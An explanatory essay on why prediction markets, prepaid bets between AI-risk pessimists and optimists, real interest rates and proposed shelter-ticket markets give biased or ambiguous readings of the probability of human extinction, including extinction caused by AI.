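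Commenters on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, an essay about Polymarket, suggest that exchanges invest their users' stakes in Treasury bills and pay the interest to the winners. On an ordinary question, this would remove the problem and let the price settle near 5 cents. On a question about extinction, traders could profit by selling yes at any price above zero and nobody would gain by buying it, so the more precise price would be zero.

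### A market on the Second Coming

Polymarket came close to testing this argument with a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Almost all of its users presumably put the chance near zero, and one commenter on the essay pointed out that people would probably stop using money if he did return, so a winning yes share might be worthless. Yet soon after the market opened, yes shares were trading steadily at 3 cents. Users had put $3.3 million into the contract by the end of the year, Bloomberg reported in *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

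According to the essay, nobody corrected the price because pushing it down to 1 cent would have meant locking up more than a million dollars until the end of the year for a return of about 1%. Another commenter calculated that a no share bought at 97.3 cents with nine months left would earn about 3.6% a year, when a one-year Treasury bill paid 4%. For nine months at 4%, the formula above gives a limit of 2.9 cents, almost exactly the price. The price did rise above the limit for a time. According to Coinlive, relaying Bloomberg's report, the 5.5% went to people who bought no at the peak in April, which implies a yes price of just under 4 cents. Some of the excess may have compensated traders for the trouble of moving money into Polymarket and the risk of leaving it there.

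It is less obvious why anyone bought yes. The essay reports a theory from Jesse Richardson, a Polymarket trader, that the buyers meant to sell before the end of the year. When a more exciting market opened, people who held no would pay a premium to get their money out. This had happened during the 2024 election. Kamala Harris had almost no chance of winning Kentucky, but the price of yes on that contract rose from 0.3 cents in late October to about 1.5 cents on election day because holders of no needed cash for other bets. Anyone who had bought yes in October could make five times their money. Polymarket also pays users for keeping buy and sell offers open, and at extreme prices it requires offers on both sides, which encourages even people who think an event is impossible to bid for yes.

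Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, set up a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The market is due to close in 2027 without an answer and return everyone's stakes, so traders can profit only by reselling their shares before then. Someone who buys yes can sell if the price rises and use the profit elsewhere on the site. The survey *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found this market at 13% in about early 2025, while a very similar one without the early close, by the user Martin Randall, stood at 5%. The early close may have removed part of the incentive to bet on no, but the survey notes that people who share Yudkowsky's views may also be more likely to find his market. Traders in his market gain by predicting what later traders will pay, and if they are wrong about extinction, they may not find out before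 the market closes.

### What the sites and their users say

Metaculus has answered complaints about the incentive by pointing out that it has no betting, only scores, track records and medals. It encourages forecasters to predict what they truly believe even where extinction biases the incentives. In a comment quoted in a discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one user wrote half-jokingly that the best strategy was to enter the lowest probability allowed, because nobody would care about the result if humanity died out. The person quoting him suspected that many forecasters took such advice seriously or put little effort into long-term questions, and advised readers not to defer to Metaculus on those questions.

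Forecasters have little incentive to lie on the 2100 question, however. A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is 5% but reports 1% improves her logarithmic score by about 0.04 if humanity survives, and she has to wait until 2100 for that gain. But she also has little incentive to think carefully about her answer. The 1% on Metaculus is therefore best treated as the answer to an unpaid survey, whose quality depends on how seriously the participants took it.

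Manifold users describe its markets in much the same way. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several, including one on whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly. A commenter on the list called such markets "mana-weighted polls", because traders who can't benefit from a yes are in effect stating an opinion, weighted by the mana they bet. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* also compares the prices to opinion polls, and adds that even people who expect to win by betting no can earn more mana elsewhere in the meantime.

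Weighting a poll by mana could improve it, since users who have predicted other events well have more to stake. But those users also lose the most by tying up mana for decades, while someone who wants to draw attention to a danger may be happy to spend it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 14% on Dillard's market could be too high or too low as a summary of what Manifold's users believe.

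Another Manifold market, about Yudkowsky's views, runs to 2030. Its creator argued that the possible end of the world distorts the price less than one might think, because most people do not expect the world to end before then and so bet as normal. Manifold at the time also lent users mana without interest, so anyone sure that the world would end early could bet freely on later questions, knowing they would never have to repay the loan.

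This is a reasonable defence of his own market, where extinction would prevent payment whichever answer was correct. It works less well for a market on extinction itself, where people who don't expect extinction can bet as normal but will bet on no, and those who do expect it gain nothing from holding yes. Free loans make the imbalance worse by removing the cost of waiting, which had kept people from buying no, so a market of traders who cared about mana would move closer to zero.

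Another user doubted that the bias was large because prediction markets gave similar answers to expert surveys. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and practised forecasters debated existential risks, produced estimates of 1% to 6% for extinction by 2100. Metaculus is at the bottom of that range, and Dillard's market is well above it. Someone replied that even close agreement would show only that the market worked about as well as a survey. People run markets because they hope that money will produce better forecasts than that.

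### Why a good record does not help

Forecasting sites support their numbers with calibration records, which compare the forecast probabilities with how often the events happened. This works for elections because favourites and outsiders both win sometimes, and people are there to record either result.

Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out within ten years. If it survives, a forecaster who said 20% gets a Brier penalty of 0.04, and one who said 1% gets 0.0001. The forecaster who was right about the risk therefore looks worse whenever anyone is alive to compare them. Asking more questions like this widens the gap between their total penalties.

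Survival may still be some evidence against very high estimates, although philosophers dispute how much survivors can learn from it. Someone who gave extinction a 50% chance every year should be surprised to be alive after ten years. But a decade without extinction hardly distinguishes a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 2%, because the chance of surviving that long is about 99% under the lower risk and 82% under the higher. Over a century, the lower risk implies about a 10% chance of extinction and the higher about 87%.

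A good record on thousands of other questions is limited evidence that a site's users forecast extinction well, because on those questions they expected a reward for being right whichever way the answer went. Poor extinction forecasts would also barely change the overall record. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary events forecast at 5% have happened, adding ten extinction questions that were also forecast at 5% and resolved no lowers the share from 5% to 4.95%. The site would look well calibrated even if its users had picked the extinction forecasts at random.

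One Manifold user has tried to leave the judgment to future experts. To resolve *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?*, he promises to poll philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences in 2100. He would ask them what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The market price was 38%, with only 17 traders. Because the question applies only if humanity survives, extinction doesn't favour one answer over another. But the experts will all be survivors, and they may have learned reasons for their survival that nobody could have known in 2023.

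### Thin trading and sites that close

Some errors in these prices would occur on any neglected question. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found a Manifold series that gave a 56% chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance of it killing at least 1,000, although the second chance cannot be lower than the first. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. Real-money exchanges have thinly traded markets too. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median trading volume of $82,000. Thin trading can push a price in either direction, and more traders usually reduce the error. They would not reduce the bias on extinction, because new traders would have no more reason to buy yes than existing ones.

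A site may also close before it can pay. Few websites last 74 years, and Metaculus or Manifold could go bankrupt or run into gambling law well before 2100. If closure is equally likely after a yes and after a no, it cancels in the bias formula and gives forecasters no new reason to lie. On a real-money exchange, the risk of closure acts like extra interest. If the exchange has a 5% chance each year of failing and losing its users' money, the ten-year limit at 4% interest rises from 32 to 60 cents. This risk makes traders less willing to bet on no, even though the missing payment for extinction gives them a reason to do so.

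The two problems are harder to separate when the disaster could close the site. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%, with seven traders. Yudkowsky commented there that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. A yes bet could therefore pay out only in the narrower case where AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold can still settle its bets. A trader who agreed with Yudkowsky and wanted to win mana would bet on the probability of that case alone, leaving out most of the danger Yudkowsky had in mind.

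## Does paying the pessimist first repair the bet?

A trader who holds a yes share on extinction to the end earns nothing, because the payment would come too late. Two people who disagree can avoid this with a prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays the pessimist immediately and the pessimist repays a larger sum if extinction has not happened by a set date. The pessimist has her money before either outcome, and the repayment falls due only if people are alive to make it. However, the bet does depend on interest rates and on whether the pessimist will repay.

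### The 2007 proposal

Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in August 2007, after seeing an online poll about the date of the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and transforms the world. He thought a market might be slightly more useful than a poll, but a bet that pays only if the market ceases to exist is hard to sell. He therefore suggested betting on when gold would become worthless. Suppose one person expects this in 2020 and another in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and the first then pays back two ounces a year until 2030. If gold becomes worthless in 2020, the first person repays nothing. The payments would be the same whether a catastrophe or a benign Singularity made gold worthless, so Yudkowsky proposed asking the participants which they expected.

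The economist Robin Hanson objected that such bets would only reveal interest rates. In Yudkowsky's example, the pessimist repays two ounces for each ounce received ten years earlier, which is a loan at 7.2% a year. Someone might accept that rate because she expects never to repay, or because she wants to spend sooner. An interest rate combines the two reasons, and Hanson thought it would be very hard to separate them.

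Yudkowsky replied that a market whose participants were actually thinking about the Singularity might arrive at a different rate from the bond market. Hanson said he would like to see markets in very long-term interest rates, but that nobody could make traders think about a particular topic. They would think about whatever helped them estimate the price. Yudkowsky later accepted that the scheme would not work, as John_Maxwell notes in *2007 Articles/Summaries*. In a 2012 discussion, *Betting on bad futures*, Yudkowsky called Hanson's objection "a bit knockdown" and wrote that he should just have said "Oops".

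### Three bets

Ten years after the proposal, Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet himself. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, paid him $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human interests ends the world before 1 January 2030. If the official price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another or ask a third party.

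Most of the written terms concern what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI systems control everything else. Yudkowsky wins if no such humans remain and an AI outside human control is diverting most of the resources that humanity could have used in space to things of little value. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI to end the world. He wrote that he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect his winnings in any of those cases.

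In 2024, Vasco Grilo made a larger bet with Gregory Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and gave it about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI instead of to Colbourn. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must send €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028. Grilo planned to give the money to The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

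Colbourn had also tried to get Caplan to bet, at first without success. On 21 April 2026, Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, on his blog *Bet On It*, that he had paid Colbourn (whose name he spells Colburn) $250. Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan said the terms were the same as those Yudkowsky had accepted, but he now stands to double his money in less than four years instead of thirteen.

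### The break-even belief

Suppose the optimist pays one dollar now and the pessimist must repay k dollars after T years if the disaster has not happened. She gives the disaster probability p. Suppose also that a dollar today is worth as much to her as (1 + r)^T dollars on the due date, if she is alive to use them. This is the sum that a dollar would grow to at an interest rate of r. Measured in dollars on the due date, she gains (1 + r)^T from the bet and expects to repay (1 − p) · k. The bet therefore favours her if

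p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / k.

In all three bets, k is 2. The repayments rise with inflation, so r is an interest rate after inflation. The table gives the break-even belief at four rates. The last column gives the annual rate at which a dollar would double by the due date.

| Bet | Years | r = 0% | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% | Rate that doubles the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 50% | 35% | 6% | any belief | 5.5% |
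| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 50% | 46% | 40% | 29% | 20.8% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 | 50% | 46% | 40% | 29% | 20.6% |

A pessimist who accepts one of these bets for the money alone shows only that her belief is above the break-even level for her own r. If r is 2%, accepting the 2017 terms is consistent with a belief of 36% or 99%. If r is 5%, it is also consistent with a belief of 7%. We therefore can't infer even a lower limit on her belief from the bet unless we know how much she prefers money now to money later.

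An optimist could narrow the range by raising k until the pessimist refused. At an r of 2% over thirteen years, the most a pessimist should agree to repay per dollar is about $2.60 if they give the catastrophe a 50% chance, $13 if they give it 90%, and $129 if they give it 99%. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted a ratio close to the highest of these on a different question. A commenter on Caplan's announcement, entirelyuseless, reported paying him $10 in 2008, with Yudkowsky to repay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. Without discounting, these terms suit anyone who gives that combination less than a 1% chance, including someone who expects no superintelligence.

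The formula also assumes that r doesn't depend on p. But someone who expects a disaster has reason to spend more and save less even without a bet. If she can save or borrow freely at an interest rate of r, she will do so until an extra dollar today is worth the same to her as (1 + r)^T dollars on the due date, counted only in the cases where she survives. Her gain from the bet is then (1 − p)(1 + r)^T, her expected repayment is still (1 − p) · k, and the factor 1 − p cancels. The bet therefore favours her only if k is less than (1 + r)^T, whatever she believes about the disaster, which is Hanson's objection in algebraic form.

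Several people made the same point about the actual bets. The economist Scott Sumner asked Caplan how the 2017 bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. Another person calculated that Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at 6% and owed $213 in 2030. That loan would probably have been cheaper than the bet, because inflation of 2% a year would raise the $200 he owes Caplan to $259. A critic of Colbourn's 2024 bet suggested that Colbourn borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that a loan against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might become more expensive. If a person cannot borrow elsewhere, r can differ from the market rate and belief can affect the decision again, but an outsider then knows even less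 about r.

The optimist's decision reveals even less about how likely he thinks extinction is. Like the buyer of a no share, he compares the bet with his savings only for the case where he survives. Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Grilo made a similar calculation. He expected his stake to grow by a factor of 1.20 in the stock market over the period of his bet, so the bet was worthwhile for him if he received at least 60% of the promised repayment. Neither calculation includes a probability of extinction, so an optimist who gave extinction a 30% chance could have reached the same answers.

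This also limits what a market in prepaid bets could show. After Grilo announced his bet, several other people offered to bet against Colbourn, some for up to six figures. If optimists compete to lend, they will accept ever smaller repayments until k is close to what an ordinary loan of similar risk would earn. The terms would then reflect the pessimists' creditworthiness and the general interest rate (whether economy-wide rates contain a usable signal is a separate question).

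### Will the pessimist still have the money?

The economist Garett Jones, writing on Econlib (2012), called the prepaid bet an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist collects a premium now and pays out only if things turn out well. He thought her main obstacle was her trustworthiness. He suggested that she promise about $2 after twelve years for each dollar received if she could offer collateral, and perhaps $4 if she could not. These terms amount to loans at 5.9% and 12.2% a year. The difference between the rates compensates the optimist for the risk of default and has nothing to do with the disaster.

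The pessimist's own belief creates the risk that she won't repay. A participant in *Betting on bad futures* imagined Alice, who expects the world to end, trying to borrow from Bob, who does not. Alice would spend everything before the date she predicts, and Bob would realise this and never lend to her. Others answered that Alice would still have her skills and could work to repay him, although she might declare bankruptcy instead. Someone later suggested letting the pessimist repay a year after the bet is decided, so that she can spend everything beforehand and then earn the money back.

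Default also changes what can be inferred from the bet. If the pessimist thinks she has only a chance d of repaying if she survives, the break-even belief falls to 1 − (1 + r)^T / (d · k). On the 2017 terms with an r of 2%, it falls from 35% to 19% if d is 80%, and to less than 1% if d is 65%. In a prepaid bet, the payment due after a no is the one that may be missing, which again favours one answer. A larger k would make default more likely, so an optimist can't just ask for $129 per dollar to test whether somebody believes 99%.

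Ordinary death has the same effect as default. One commenter on the 2007 proposal described an old hedonist who expects to die within a few years, does not care about his heirs and wants extra money. He gains from the bet even if he thinks the world will last forever. If he has a 20% chance of dying before the due date, his break-even belief on the 2017 terms is again 19%. In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed binding the bettor's estate, and the 2017 bet does so. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, provided the heir has inherited more than $200 from him. This clause protects the optimist, but it changes the pessimist's calculation only if she cares what her heirs receive.

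Jones's remedy for default is collateral, but if the pessimist receives $100 and has to lock away $200 until the due date, she has less to spend before the end than if she had never made the bet. She could do better by selling the asset and spending the proceeds. The commenter gwern pointed out that a house is an exception, because its owner can mortgage it and go on living in it until the disaster.

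Colbourn tried to use this exception. He had been offering for about a year to bet up to $250,000, with a house in Manchester as security, and had found one taker, for about $30. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him a court would probably not enforce the contract. Another commenter thought a court might see it as a home loan at about 14% a year, which could break the rules on mortgage lending. The bet with Grilo has no collateral. Colbourn instead offered his public reputation as security, which he said was worth more to him than the money.

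When critics told Colbourn that locking up money would cancel his gain, he replied that he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years and meant to keep about half of his savings for that case anyway. Pledging money he didn't intend to spend would cost him little. This answer is reasonable for someone who thinks extinction within five years is 50% likely, but someone who thinks it is 99% likely would have little reason to hold such savings, so collateral costs more for pessimists who are more certain.

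One critic argued that Colbourn could not make the bet in good faith. The critic said that if Colbourn thought the world was probably doomed, he ought to spend every euro on trying to save it and worry about his reputation only if people survived. Colbourn rejected this as the kind of short-term thinking that had created the danger. Grilo expected the risk to look much the same at the end of 2027 as in 2024, which would give Colbourn no new reason to default.

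### What is money worth before the end?

Caplan argues that the pessimist benefits from having extra money to spend in the last days. He adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he writes they obviously would do if they took their view seriously. *You can't really bet on doom* describes the 2017 bet as giving the pessimist thirteen years to have as much fun as possible with $100, and points out that this suits people who strongly prefer the present.

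How much a pessimist should borrow depends on how sure she is and how badly she would live if she were wrong. Suppose she expects to have $100,000 to spend before the due date and another $100,000 over an equally long period afterwards, and values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to what she is already spending. She can borrow on Caplan's terms, repaying two dollars for each one, and ignores other interest. If she gives extinction a 50% chance, she should borrow nothing. At 60% she should borrow about $7,000, and at 90% about $36,000, which would leave her only $27,000 for the second period if the world survived. Caplan's argument has some force against people who are nearly certain, but someone who gives extinction a 50% or 60% chance can refuse to borrow heavily without being insincere.

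Many people also want money for things that pay off slowly, such as a home, a pension or their children's education. A short final period makes such plans pointless, so an early dollar may be worth less to them than the formula assumes. If it is worth half as much, the break-even belief on the 2017 terms with an r of 2% rises from 35% to 68%. One person who expected transformative AI soon wrote that money already mattered little to him and that he would get no benefit from the bet at any odds, even with payment in advance. Default and personal death can make a person with a low belief accept, while this objection can make a person with a high belief refuse. (Some commenters would rather bet on survivable events, such as a moratorium on data centres.)

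*doom loans* treats extinction and a post-scarcity utopia as economically equivalent, because nobody cares about repaying in either. Under the written terms of the 2017 bet, Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan $200 in a utopia with living humans, but losing the money would not matter to him. The p in the formula is thus the chance that the debt will not be a burden, because people are either dead or so rich that $200 means nothing to them.

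### When the stake goes to a cause

Grilo's payment to PauseAI avoids the problem of what a pessimist could buy before the end. Colbourn wanted to spend the money on preventing the disaster, and he thought $10,000 would do far more good in 2024 than $19,000 at the end of 2027. A donor who values money now at more than twice the same amount later would find the bet worthwhile even if he were certain to repay, so Colbourn's acceptance puts no lower limit on p. It still shows that he takes the danger seriously, since someone who thought AI harmless would see little use in PauseAI. The donation may also change the probability of the disaster, which the break-even formula treats as fixed.

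Colbourn's own figures confirm that the formula doesn't describe his reasons for accepting the bet. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, which puts his probability for the period of the bet just under 50%. At an r of zero, he should have expected to lose a little money. He accepted partly because he hoped to more than double his investments if humanity survived, which would make the repayment affordable. He also wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger entirely. One commenter objected that people learn less from bets when somebody accepts a financial loss for publicity and presents the bet as a statement of belief.

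Yudkowsky gave an even less informative reason for the 2017 bet. In 2016 he had lost several thousand dollars on each of two bets, betting against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan had won all of his own bets. Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit both records by betting Caplan that the world would end. He also warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability.

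## Can the price of things wanted before the end reveal the risk?

A prepaid bet depends on the finances and motives of two people. A price set by many people might be more informative, as long as they trade something whose value changes before the disaster, so that nobody has to pay afterwards. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save, which should raise interest rates. They also have more reason to want a place in a shelter. Economists have looked for the effect on interest rates in bond markets, and Robin Hanson has proposed a market to measure the demand for shelter.

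### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

Suppose a person considers saving a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r, meaning a rate after inflation. Three things reduce what the repayment is worth to her today. She is impatient, which lowers its value at a rate ρ. She expects her spending to grow by g, and an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, which lowers its value by g/σ, where σ measures how willing she is to move spending from one year to another. Finally, there is a probability δ that humanity dies out during the year and the repayment is worth nothing. She is content with what she is saving when the interest exactly makes up for all three:

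(1 + r) · e^(−ρ) · e^(−g/σ) · (1 − δ) = 1.

For small values, ln(1 + r) is close to r and −ln(1 − δ) is close to δ, so taking logarithms gives

r ≈ ρ + g/σ + δ.

A 2% yearly chance of extinction therefore adds about two points to the real rate. Without the last term, the formula is the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who also proposed measuring belief through choices.

In a prepaid bet, the pessimist's belief can cancel out because she can borrow elsewhere at the market rate. But if everyone in an economy wants to borrow and spend before the end, nobody is left to lend, and the interest rate has to rise until people are willing to save again. The δ in the formula is also the unconditional probability of extinction, not the probability conditional on survival, because a saver who trades money now for money later gives up the money now whether or not extinction occurs.

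The table shows how many percentage points a given chance of extinction would add to the annual interest rate on a bond that lasts the whole period.

| Chance of extinction | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 | 0.94 |

Only a large and fairly near risk would noticeably affect prices. Metaculus users give a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the difference between that and the 14% on Dillard's Manifold market would change the annual yield on a bond maturing in 2100 by about 0.2 percentage points.

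### The case that markets do not expect transformative AI

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted in a blog post that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either investors thought advanced AI was unlikely to arrive in that time, or they were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), since revised as *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They consider AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

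Chow and colleagues rely mostly on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so nobody has to guess how much inflation investors expected. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, faster growth followed higher real rates over the next 10 to 20 years. They caution that this is only a correlation and that the data points are not independent. They also use surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and find that real rates are higher where forecasters expect faster growth.

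These data test the formula's growth term. The extinction term rests mainly on theory, but the theory is stronger for it than for growth. In every type of model Chow and colleagues examine, a higher risk of death raises interest rates, whereas growth sometimes has no effect. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', for example, a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if new products keep extra money as useful as before. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that "economic growth" is not one thing.

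Expectations of faster growth and of extinction both raise real interest rates. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know only whether transformative AI is coming, but it makes the probability of extinction hard to infer. Economists usually put σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, between 0.2 and 2, so a two-point rise in real rates could mean that investors expect a new 2% yearly risk of extinction, or that they expect growth to be 0.4 to 4 points faster. Low rates would be evidence against both, but high rates would not show which one investors expected.

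Other prices might help to distinguish people who expect doom from people who expect to be rich soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) suggests that people who expected doom would bid up the price of enjoyable consumption goods. But people who expected to be rich soon would also spend more today. Share prices are no clearer, since faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

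### Bond yields around new AI models

If investors' views about AI affect interest rates, rates should move when AI companies reveal how capable their systems are. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this with US government bonds. The July 2026 version examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus users moved their forecast for the arrival of general AI earlier.

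The statistical support depends on the length of the window. Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with those around randomly chosen dates and corrected for having tested many bonds. A movement that large had about a 4% probability of arising by chance within 15 trading days of a release, and 13% within 30 trading days.

Under the simplest model, the result is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict. Each release would have lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Investors must then have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, which would imply at least a 25% chance of an extreme outcome within ten years. It seems unlikely that bond investors believed this in 2022 and then lowered their estimate as AI improved faster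 than forecasters had expected. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes surprisingly large and consider other explanations, including that AI enriches people who save more or makes the US government more likely to repay its debts.

Comparing an ordinary government bond with an inflation-linked bond that matures on the same day can test whether changing fears of extinction explain the whole movement in prices. Both bonds become worthless if humanity has died out by then, so a higher chance of extinction lowers both prices in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. But the ratio changed around the releases for bonds of nine years or more, so investors must also have changed their minds about worlds in which money still has value, perhaps expecting lower inflation there.

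*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, whose weights anyone can download. Across 47 releases, yields fell by about a tenth of a point around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Forecasts for general AI shifted similarly around both kinds. If the yield movements reflected fear of extinction, investors would have to think that open models raise the danger and closed ones reduce it. Some people argue that open models are more dangerous, but investors might equally have been reacting to who would profit.

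### Other forces and distant dates

"Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. Many estimates of the US rate have risen by about one point since 2020. With everything else fixed, a new 1% yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate by one point. But over the three-day windows around AI releases, each of the paper's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve for none of it, so most of the rise is unexplained. An unexplained movement of this size would hide all but the largest risks in the table.

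Economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025) models households competing to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives, and expects this competition to raise rates well before any breakthrough. In another model, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to almost zero. Maresca advises caution in reading long-term yields as a forecast of transformative AI.

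An AI takeover that left people alive could also lower rates. Suppose investors see a 2% yearly chance of a takeover that would leave them much poorer, though governments would still honour their bonds. If a dollar would then be worth four times as much to them, they would want to save more now, and the real rate would fall by almost six points. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would instead raise the rate by two points.

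The people who worry about extinction may also be too few to move the interest rate much. Suppose they put the yearly risk at 10% and account for a twentieth of all spending, while everyone else ignores the risk. If everyone can borrow freely and values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to what they spend, the worried group adds about half a percentage point to the rate. Because they would have to repay what they borrowed, after ten years without a disaster they would account for less than 2% of spending, and their effect on the rate would shrink in proportion.

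A professional investor who noticed the error would have little reason to correct it. If she thinks the real yield on a 20-year bond with a single final payment should be 4% instead of 2%, she can bet that its price will fall. If other investors soon agree, the price drops by 32%. If they take fifteen years to agree, it drops by only 9%, because the bond has just five years left. If they never agree before humanity dies out, she earns nothing. Her profit depends on persuading other investors in time, and few of them plan decades ahead.

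In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

### Tickets to a shelter

Because many things affect interest rates, Hanson wanted people to trade something more closely tied to disaster. In *Refuge Markets*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagined a shelter in a mine, with years of food and power, where forty hunter-gatherers or farmers and ten technical experts would live with thirty amateurs. A refuge ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. The organisers would auction tickets years ahead, and people would then trade them. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the costs, so someone would have to subsidize the project to gain the information and improve the chance of human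 survival.

Hanson refined the plan in *Compare Refuge, Resort*. The price of a refuge ticket would depend on interest rates, general wealth and the local economy as well as on danger. He therefore proposed building a resort next to each refuge, with equally plain living conditions but little protection. The resort could be a cheap airport hotel with the refuge dug underneath. The holder of a refuge ticket would report to the resort on the date, and staff would take her to the refuge. If a disaster struck while she was there, experts would seal the doors and she would stay until they reopened them. His disaster indicator would be the number of resort tickets that people would give for one refuge ticket.

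Suppose a week at the resort is worth $500 to a buyer, and a week in the refuge is worth the same if nothing happens. She thinks a disaster has a 1 in 5,000 chance of striking that week and that the refuge would raise her chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points. The refuge therefore lowers her chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. If she would pay $500 for that, the refuge ticket is worth $1,000 to her and the indicator is 2. If the chance of disaster doubles, the indicator rises to 3.

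The indicator would also be 3 if the risk stayed the same and she valued her survival twice as much. To calculate a probability from it, someone would have to know what she would pay to survive into a ruined world, which is the problem of state-dependent utility again. But if that value stays the same from week to week, the indicator can show how the risk changes. The part above 1 is proportional to the risk, so a move from 2 to 3 means the risk has doubled.

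### Tickets that depend on a policy

Hanson thought the most useful tickets would be valid only if a particular event happened first. His first example was a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia. Later he suggested tickets valid only if governments had begun a geo-engineering programme (a large-scale attempt to alter the climate) by a set date, and others valid only if they had not. If the indicator was 2 with the programme and 3 without it, traders would expect half as much danger with the programme.

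This does not prove that the programme itself halves the danger. Suppose it does halve the danger in any given climate, but governments will begin it only if the climate turns out to be four times as dangerous as it is now. If the indicator is 2 without the programme, it will be 3 with it, because traders expect twice as much danger where governments adopt the programme as where they don't. The prices would be accurate, but a government that took the difference between them as the programme's effect would reject a programme that reduces the danger.

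Commenters on Overcoming Bias were more worried that nobody would honour the tickets. One doubted that the guards would turn away their own families to keep a place for a stranger. Another imagined a ticket holder insisting that a five-year-old contract entitled him to a place ahead of a pregnant woman. Hanson (2007) had described the same weakness in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, writing that in a severe crisis a judge who would not normally take a bribe might do so to save his life.

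Hanson answered that the tickets need only a substantial chance of working. In the example, if buyers think that staff would honour one refuge ticket in four in a disaster, the indicators for the two policies fall from 2 and 3 to 1.25 and 1.5. The part above 1 is still half as large with the programme as without it. The comparison fails only if the policy changes the chance that staff will honour the tickets, and Hanson asked which policies could plausibly do that. A law that let the government seize private shelters in an emergency might. If it cut the chance from one half to one tenth, the indicator would fall as though the law had removed 80% of the danger.

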